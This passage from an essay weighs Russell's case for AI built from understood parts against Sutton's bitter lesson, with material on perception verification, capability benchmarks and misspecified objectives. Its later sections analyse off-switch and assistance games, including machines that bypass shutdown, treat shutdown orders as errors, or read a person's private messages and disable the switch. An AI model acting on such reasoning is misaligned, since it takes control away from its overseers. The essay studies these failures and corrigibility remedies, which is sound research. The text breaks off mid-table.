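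More varied sums would fix this. If two 4s make 8, for example, a network that reads every 4 the same way has to read it as 4. Under some other rules, no amount of data can prevent such misreadings. In a simplified driving task, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still makes the right decision every time. Marconato and colleagues show that when different concepts lead to the same answers under the rules, a sufficiently flexible network can reach a perfect training score while using the wrong concepts, even with unlimited data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. In the driving task, the symmetry comes from "or", because swapping pedestrians and red lights leaves the rule unchanged.

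The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network. An ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency could drive on when there are people in the road. The mistake also undermines formal verification. A verifier might prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, and the proof would be valid, but it would actually show that the car stops at red lights.

The most direct remedy is to have people label the pedestrians and red lights in the training images, but this costs money, so developers often train on the final answers alone. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes tying each concept to prototypes, typical examples of it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids substantial labelling. Even a network trained on labels may learn a rule that agrees with the intended concept only in ordinary cases,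 as KataGo's apparently did for groups of stones. But labels let engineers measure how often the network gets "pedestrian" wrong, which they can't do by checking only whether the car stopped.

### Ten misses in a row

An error rate per image isn't enough, because a car sees the same pedestrian many times. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, and the car is in danger only if it misses the same person in ten consecutive frames. The risk depends on whether the misses have a common cause:

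| How misses happen | Misses per frame | Probability of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| The detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in every frame, and its other misses are independent | 1 in 1,000 | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Whatever causes one miss causes all ten | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ |

In the middle row, only about a tenth of the misses have a lasting cause, such as dark clothing at night, but they account for nearly all the danger. Accuracy measured frame by frame would be 99.9 per cent in every row.

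Testers can distinguish these cases by counting encounters with pedestrians instead of frames. A minute of video of one person at ten frames per second then counts as one trial, not 600. The three million failure-free trials behind a one-in-a-million claim must therefore be three million separate encounters. The sum that bounded the vehicle's failures in the section on verification also requires the failure rate per encounter. Engineers can't calculate that from the rate per frame without knowing how errors in different frames are related.

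### What engineers can prove about a network

Mathematicians can prove that small changes to a particular image won't change the label a network gives it. One method limits how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. Suppose moving an image by a distance d changes the gap between the two highest scores by at most d. If the gap is 0.4, every image less than 0.4 away gets the same label.

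*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this method to networks with billions of parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it beats earlier work by 8 per cent for a distance of 1 and by 3 per cent for a distance of about 0.14. This is progress in scale, but the distances are tiny. If brightness values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white moves an image by √3, or about 1.7. A distance of 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by less than one of the usual 256 levels. Such a proof covers slight sensor noise and the invisible alterations that attackers use, but not a pedestrian who turns around or opens an umbrella. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the network labels a person as a post, every nearby image will get the same wrong label.

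Other tools check a finished network against a formal property of its inputs and outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that tested their tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The competition used shallow, narrow vision transformers because larger ones are hard to verify.

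Statistical bounds work for networks of any size. If testers draw n images independently from the conditions of use, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error rate will be within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate. With 11,108 images and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 1.3 percentage points. The bound stops applying if the conditions change.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used 11,108 images to analyse a whole system. Boeing was developing an experimental system to steer aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is heading. The analysis had three steps:

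1. They measured how often each true position or heading led to each estimate. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet was right in 67.5 per cent of images, reported a left heading in 30.4 per cent and a right heading in 2.1 per cent.
2. They replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities, and added simple models of the controller and the plane's movement.
3. A probabilistic model checker calculated the chance that the plane would stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees from it.

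The checker took less than a tenth of a second for a 30-step version, and a larger network would not have changed that time. But this calculation treats the measured frequencies as exact. When Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed for sampling error, they couldn't check more than four steps within two hours.

They also added a guard that rejects an image when activity inside TaxiNet matches patterns associated with large errors. About 82 per cent of images passed, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 76 per cent on those images, compared with 70 per cent on all images. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures. In the model, each new image has an independent 18 per cent chance of failing, so five failures in a row happen about once in 5,400 attempts. Failures on a real taxiway are probably not independent, since low sun that spoils one image is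 likely to spoil the next four.

Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume fixed conditions and representative images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found out how much that matters. They divided TaxiNet's images by lighting and found that it estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of an excessive deviation over 40 steps, for a plane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead at least nine times in ten:

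| Lighting | Chance of an excessive deviation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Redrawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the figure engineers get if they put all the images into one table. That figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct figure for a dark day. Real light doesn't change at random from one moment to the next, so errors persist, as in the pedestrian example.

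Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. Suppose that under every listed condition the chance of failure in one period is at most ε, and that after each period without a failure the plane still meets the starting requirements for the next. Then the chance of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever order the conditions occur in. With ε at 1 per cent and ten periods, this bound is about 9.6 per cent. The rule gives a compositional guarantee for a system that contains a large unexplained network, but the guarantee covers only the listed conditions. It doesn't cover fog, for example, unless someone has thought to include it and collected images of it.

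### Waymo's car as a test case

In his 2022 essay, Russell wrote that the modular approach he favoured was already the basis for Waymo's cars. That description does not fit Waymo's current system well.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large "foundation model". An encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. A second encoder, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. These components mainly exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Waymo can train the whole model end to end. The model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo uses for simulation, evaluation and safety checks.

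Waymo has moved further from Russell's position since he wrote. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it calls the industry's old arrangement of separate specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and prefers to let data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what matters. Neither account describes a central model built on logic or probability theory.

But Waymo also rejects a single network that turns pixels directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems couldn't meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end route, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving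 systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained his company's choice by saying that modular code was much easier to debug but that it was very difficult to write human values into it. Russell was right that an explicit representation of objects is useful for safety, but Waymo now uses it to check the network and no longer relies on it for most of the driving.

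The check is a separate layer on board the car that tests every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it independent but also AI-based. According to the 2025 account, the foundation model supplies signals for this validation. If the check relies on the encoder's list of objects and the encoder misses a pedestrian, the check will approve a path through that person.

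A monitor can avoid some of this by checking a property that doesn't mention pedestrians. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 7.5 + 15²/12, or about 26 metres, to stop. Engineers can define "no lidar reflection in the car's path within 26 metres" exactly, without specifying what a person looks like. However, the car may then brake for steam or a plastic bag. The rule also doesn't cover a child who is still on the pavement but about to run into the road, because the car would have to predict what the child will do.

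Redundant sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Radar works in fog and heavy rain that obscure a camera, so adding radar to a camera helps more than adding a second camera. Suppose two sensors each miss one object in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same object one time in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in bad weather, which occurs 1 per cent of the time, each sensor misses 5 per cent of objects in that weather. Both then miss the same object about 25 times in a million overall, even if their errors are otherwise independent. Waymo also combines its sensors in one encoder, so a fault in that network could remove the benefit of redundancy.

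### How much assurance is left

A system with a neural perception module is easier to assure than one large network, unless assurance means a proof from the design alone. Nobody can derive from the module's weights that its "pedestrian" label refers to pedestrians. But engineers can still prove what the car does after a correct detection, and account for the measured chance of a wrong one, as they did for the dirty lens. They can also find out whether an accident came from perception or planning, and improve that part.

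A neural perception module makes assurance conditional rather than breaking the chain. The condition is a measurable assumption that the network's errors in use are no more frequent or persistent than in the tests. Monitors and second sensors can greatly reduce the resulting risk, but the size of that reduction must also be measured, so the final guarantee can be only as strong as the testing.

For cars, that may be good enough. In June, Waymo (2026) published figures covering more than 220 million driverless miles, with 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but they are serious evidence for its method, which relies more on driving and measurement than on proof. Even 220 million miles without a failure would only establish, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about one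 per 73 million miles, and only if the software and the roads had stayed the same. Russell wants far stronger guarantees for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and their developers couldn't build up a record like this one without risking a catastrophe.

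## The bitter lesson and the evidence on capability

Waymo's move from separate hand-designed modules to one large trained model follows a pattern that Richard Sutton sees throughout the history of AI. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. If he is right, systems that learn more for themselves will keep outperforming systems that rely on people's knowledge of a problem. That would cast doubt on premise 4 of Russell's case, that systems made of understood parts can be capable enough to replace networks.

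### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons from 70 years of AI research:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than when they started a project.
2. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the improvement levels off. The added knowledge also complicates a system, which makes it harder to use more computation.
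4. The breakthroughs therefore come, in the end, from search and learning.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of computation halves every two years. A hand-written rule that makes a program ten times as efficient then saves as much as waiting just under seven years. If the rule also prevents the program from using more computation later, it eventually becomes a handicap.

Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice because researchers have limited time and get attached to their own ideas. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the lesson was an observation about one period of history and might not hold for the next 70 years.

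### How well his four cases fit

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching some 200 million positions a second. But it also contained a lot of human chess knowledge. Its engineers designed the roughly 8,000 features it used to score positions, and grandmasters prepared its openings. AlphaZero is a better example of the bitter lesson. Twenty years later, it learned chess from the rules alone and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

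Go fits the bitter lesson best. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. KataGo's designer later put some human knowledge back, such as inputs that mark groups with few liberties, to help the program learn with much less computing power. This agrees with Sutton's claim that human knowledge helps in the short term.

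The speech case is the most interesting one for Russell. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which many entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton says that hidden Markov models won out. These give a sequence of speech sounds x and a recording y the probability

P(x, y) = P(x₁) × P(y₁ | x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂) × …

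This is a Bayesian network. Each xₜ stands for the sound that the speaker is making at time t, and the system learns the probabilities from recordings. So the method that beat hand-written knowledge had a defined semantics and learned content, as Russell recommends, and its success supports him. But decades later, developers used neural networks to estimate P(yₜ | xₜ) and then replaced the whole chain with networks trained end to end, which counts against him.

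In computer vision, researchers used to program systems to look for edges and other features. Sutton says modern networks keep only convolution and a few similar assumptions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that convolution is itself human knowledge, because people designed it to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. He thought a network would need many times more computation to learn this for itself.

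Google researchers effectively tested this in 2020 with the vision transformer, which drops most of that assumption. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Brooks was right that the assumption was useful and would take a lot of resources to replace, but enough data and computation did replace it, as Sutton predicted.

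### Where the human knowledge went

Brooks's broader objection has held up better. He argued that people still supplied their knowledge, but now through the training data, labels and network design. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that the human work had gone away.

Language models are the obvious example, since they learn from text that people wrote. The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A Go program can generate any number of equally reliable games, whereas people have to write good text. Developers even select training text to improve results on chosen benchmarks. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on experts' worked examples to a "large-scale reprise of the expert systems era".

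The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that expert systems needed specialists to state their rules. A network still depends on specialists' knowledge, but it can learn from their answers to a hundred cases even if they can't state the rules they used.

Sutton has mixed feelings about language models. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite and much smaller than the world. This criticism gives Russell little support, because Sutton wants successors that depend even less on human knowledge.

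### What the lesson condemns

The lesson clearly counts against writing a general AI's knowledge by hand, as Cyc's engineers tried to do. Its implications are less clear for a language like BLOG, in which a machine could learn the content. Sutton writes in his essay that designers should build in only methods for discovering the complexity of the world. He lists simple ways of thinking about space, symmetries and objects among the things they should leave out. BLOG assumes that the world consists of objects, so he would probably oppose it.

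Russell's defenders can reply that "object" here is so general that it covers both an earthquake and a login. General-purpose programming languages also have built-in ideas such as lists and loops, and nobody thinks this stops them from using more computation. The objection is stronger against existing systems that learn programs, because their designers usually supplied much more than a language. Bayesian Program Learning started with pen strokes, and PoE-World started with a list of the objects on the screen.

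Under step 2 of the argument, a harder test for probabilistic programs is how much they gain from extra computation. Bayesian inference has the generality that Sutton favours, but the computation needed for sampling can grow so steeply with the difficulty of the problem that adding more helps very little. If people have to design a new proposal distribution for every domain to get around this, the method depends on the kind of human effort that Sutton expects to lose. Proposals learned by a network would fit his argument much better.

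The lesson doesn't rule out modular design either, since Sutton's own proposal is modular. He described the design, called OaK for "options and knowledge", in a May 2026 lecture at MIT, covered by The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The agent notices features of its world, sets itself small problems based on them, and learns a way of behaving, called an option, to solve each one. Sutton's example is a baby trying to make a toy repeat its sound. The agent then learns what each option leads to and uses that knowledge to plan. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, every component learns continually.

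Several of these parts have defined meanings. The value function predicts future reward and the transition model predicts the consequences of actions, so anyone can compare their outputs with what happens. This design is closer to Russell's position than the debate over hand-coding and learning suggests. But an OaK agent would keep inventing features that nobody had named, so a correct safety case might no longer describe the agent a few days later. Sutton also said he couldn't yet show large-scale examples, because networks still can't learn continually without forgetting what they knew or losing the ability to learn.

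### Russell's forecasts

Russell's 2022 forecast of a swing back to modular systems has until 2032 to come true. In the same essay, he suggested that progress on language might bring intelligent personal assistants and search engines that answer questions from what they have read. Both have arrived, but they run on large language models, the kind of system he expected the field to rely on less.

Russell told the Senate in 2023 that language models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, could not deliberate for long before answering, had difficulty devising complex plans, and could not correctly add numbers with many digits. He also doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way.

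The research organisation METR measures something close to planning. It estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

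A success rate of one half is useful to a programmer who can try again, but it is far from assurance. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, a model that succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks would reach a 99 per cent success rate only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

Other measures have risen just as quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported a score of about half a per cent for the best model. By September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent on a corrected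 set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). ICLR Blogposts points out that OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath data for earlier results, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, though this is the company's own count.

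Russell's claims have fared as follows:

| Claim from 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models can't add long numbers | Overtaken, since models can write out the steps or run code |
| They can't deliberate before answering | Overtaken by models that reason in text first |
| They have difficulty with complex plans | Overtaken for many software tasks that take a person several hours; unsettled for much longer projects |
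| They have no memory beyond the text in front of them | Partly overtaken, since software can save and retrieve notes, but the weights don't change in use |
| More data and computing power alone won't produce AGI | Untested, because developers also changed their methods |

Russell told the senators that many groups were trying to overcome these weaknesses and that it was "foolhardy" to bet against human ingenuity. He also said that the core ideas for the missing abilities already existed, mostly outside deep learning. That was a good observation, because reinforcement learning and search are much older than today's networks. But developers mostly used them to train and run large networks instead of going back to building systems from understood parts.

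His claim about memory points to a gap that still exists. He said that AI needed a "truly cumulative approach to learning", and Sutton similarly complains that a language model's weights never change while people are using it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

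Russell's view of AGI's timing seems to have changed during 2026. Early that year, Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* quoted him saying he had "never bought into the scaling argument". Later, Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* paraphrased him as putting AGI one to four years away. He said an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important open problems in mathematics within days. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* he said AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the professors. The two views are compatible if he thinks the breakthroughs have come or are close. But a short timeline is a problem for his proposal, because well-founded AI still needs basic research and might not be ready in time.

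### Networks with formal parts

Some of AI's best results in mathematics came from neural networks that worked with formal systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, combines a language model with a program that uses fixed rules to derive everything that follows from a diagram. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests adding a point or a line, and the program tries again. Together they solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 14 for the program alone.

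AlphaProof, from the same company, writes proofs in Lean. It works in a loop:

1. A network suggests the next step of a proof.
2. Lean rejects the step if it is invalid, and otherwise returns whatever remains to be proved.
3. A search program explores the most promising sequences of steps.
4. The network trains on the proofs that succeed.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on them, whereas contestants get nine hours.

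Sutton's lesson doesn't count against this design. People wrote Lean by hand, but like the rules of chess in AlphaZero, it defines success without specifying how to achieve it. Sutton told Patel that mathematics differs from learning about the physical world because finding a proof can be a system's goal. Conventional solvers can also do well without learning when the problem is exact. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, recommends them whenever people can write the requirements as logic, even for large problems.

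But high scores did not turn out to require formal parts. In 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, by writing proofs in ordinary English. Formal proof still matters because someone has to check whether an answer is right. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without them could contain errors.

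Systems that write programs have a similar history. A puzzle in the ARC-AGI series shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, whereas GPT-4o solved less than 10 per cent when it answered directly. Jeremy Berman also started with Python programs, but in 2025 he switched to English instructions because the rules of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 were awkward to express as code. He scored 29 per cent on that set, the best result at the time. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77 per cent on it without an outer search over candidate programs or instructions. The better performance came with weaker semantics, because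 a Python program has an exact meaning, while the meaning of an English instruction depends on how a model interprets it.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is another mixed case. Russell praised it in the Hindustan Times for building physics and chemistry into the learning process. The 2021 version had a good deal of built-in geometry. Its developers removed much of it for the 2024 version, which covered more kinds of molecule and was more accurate on many of them.

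These systems are good evidence that a network can benefit from a language with exact semantics, especially as a source of reliable feedback. They are much weaker evidence for well-founded AI, because people understand the result but not the system that produced it. A mathematician can accept a theorem from AlphaProof without knowing how the network found it, as long as the Lean statement matches what she meant. But she can't use Lean to find out what the same network would do if someone connected it to the internet and gave it a different task. Russell wants to be able to answer that question before anyone turns the system on.

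## Whether understood parts make an agent safe if its objective is wrong

A system can do harm even if engineers can predict exactly what it will do, because its objective may be wrong. Suppose someone has proved that a delivery van's planner always finds the fastest legal route. If its objective doesn't account for the eggs the van is carrying, the planner will choose a bumpy road whenever that road is quicker. Its correctness makes damage to the eggs more certain, because a planner with bugs would sometimes miss the bumpy road. Conversely, a network that sorts holiday photographs has a harmless purpose even though nobody understands its internal workings.

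### What an incomplete objective costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when an objective omits things that people value. Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. With invented starting values, the service might develop like this:

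| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Anyone who checked halfway would conclude that the objective was working. After that, the loss of variety and well-being outweighs each gain in revenue and engagement.

The loss stops at the last row because, with this constraint, pushing variety below zero frees no more resources. In other cases it has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off than any level one cares to name, whichever attributes it includes, under these conditions:

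- people always want more of every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one far enough means lowering another;
- large enough changes in any direction are either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns;
- an omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm;
- the objective never changes, and the machine optimises it as far as possible.

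The last condition is the easiest to dispute, since companies do change their objectives when results get worse. But the theorem holds for any method of optimisation, so it applies to a planner made of verified probabilistic programs as much as to an opaque network. A proof that the planner finds the optimum only confirms that the last condition holds.

Designers can't avoid a wrong objective by listing everything people value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to contracts, which leave things out because nobody can foresee every situation or enforce every term. It concludes that specifying an objective perfectly is routinely impossible.

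Two changes to the model help. If the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain in the objective is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. People can also update the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. The machine must also let people make the update.

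### Assistance games and the off switch

Russell considers it a mistake to give machines fixed objectives at all. In an assistance game, the human and the machine receive the same payoff:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the machine (R for robot), and θ is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule as the human acts, asks for things and forbids them. The machine's uncertainty changes its behavior only because it can learn about θ while people are using it. If it could never learn more, it would do best to treat the average over the possible values of θ as a fixed objective.

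Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple game of this kind to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose that a certain action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The machine knows these odds, while the human knows which case is the real one. The machine has three options:

| Choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
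|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once and bypass the switch | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 (the human vetoes it) | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the veto removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would have no such advantage. For any probabilities and payoffs U, and a human who always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

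min{ P(U > 0) × average of U when positive, P(U < 0) × average of −U when negative }

In the example, these are 6 and 4. The advantage is never negative, and is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

Now suppose the machine's prior gives the bad outcome zero probability. It calculates that acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it will act if waiting loses any value at all. If the true probability of harm is still 0.4, the human gets 2 on average instead of 6. The advantage of waiting is also small when the machine gives harm a low probability. At 0.1 per cent it is only 0.01, so a machine that loses more than that by waiting will bypass the switch.

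Human mistakes have a similar effect. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so acting is better once e exceeds 40 per cent. With payoffs of +10 and −10, a machine that would otherwise act gains by waiting only if its estimated chance of being wrong is higher than the human's. A machine that estimates its chance of being wrong at 1 per cent will therefore overrule a person who errs 2 per cent of the time. This is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

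Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the machine less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The calculation assumes that the machine's model of human preferences is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single wrong sign can lead to disaster. (CIRL is an older name for assistance games.) A machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action brings either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a bug that turns the minus into a plus. It calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, more than the safe action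 either way. If the human orders it to shut down, it treats the order as a mistake, because no value of θ would make shutting down the better choice. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The machine can never gain more than 2, so people would do better not to use it.

Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on a correct prior, because it is meant for cases in which everything else has failed. If the machine always obeys a shutdown order, whatever it calculates, the same game becomes worth 0.9. Carey recommends a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system. Current verification methods work best on modules of this size, as the seL4 kernel showed. But in another version of the game, the faulty machine takes a path on which nobody can give the order. The machine therefore also needs a reason not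 to avoid or remove the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate, strictly ranked objectives, so that the machine considers its task only after it has met the shutdown requirements.

Another objection is that deference ends once the machine has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between Russell's research centre at Berkeley and Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but their protests about the paperclips wouldn't change its plan.

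The machine may also have ways to learn other than waiting for the human, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In the first example, waiting for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 5.5. Finding out the truth by reading her private messages would be worth 6, so a machine that could do this would do better to disable the switch, read the messages and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore calls deference "hostage to the information architecture".

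Defenders can rightly reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want needs an off switch much less, although a person might still know something about the situation that the machine doesn't. But this reply doesn't help if the machine has become certain of something false. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not value learning at all, and that even one that does might not learn our actual preferences. This objection therefore depends on the prior, since Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

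Even with a correct prior and a perfectly rational human, a machine may bypass the switch if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The code is either old or new, and so is the human's operating system, with all four combinations equally likely. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the human knows which system she uses. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

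| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The best policy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and wait only with new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Bypassing the human is good for her here, but she can't easily tell this assistant from one that bypasses her for bad reasons. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time and get 2 on average. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or allowing only limited communication, makes the assistant defer less.

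Assistance games also assume that people have a consistent set of preferences to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that no true utility function exists if some human values can't be measured on a common scale, and that uncertainty about which function is right doesn't allow for there being none. Russell lists related open research problems. People act against their own preferences, as when a chess player makes a losing move. They also disagree with each other, and their preferences change over time, so a machine could mould those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

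### Helping people build houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are also hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes exact solutions as intractable in general and offers an exact method for a special class of games in which a single human action can reveal the goal.

*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell, presents the largest approximate solution. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. An assistant trained with PPO, the trial-and-error method that mastered Pong, barely helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the finished house and the player's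 next action, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The assistant practised with a simulated player based partly on 18 recorded games by five people.

| Helper | Actions by the simulated player | Share of the house the helper built | Helpfulness, rated by real players (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Network trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
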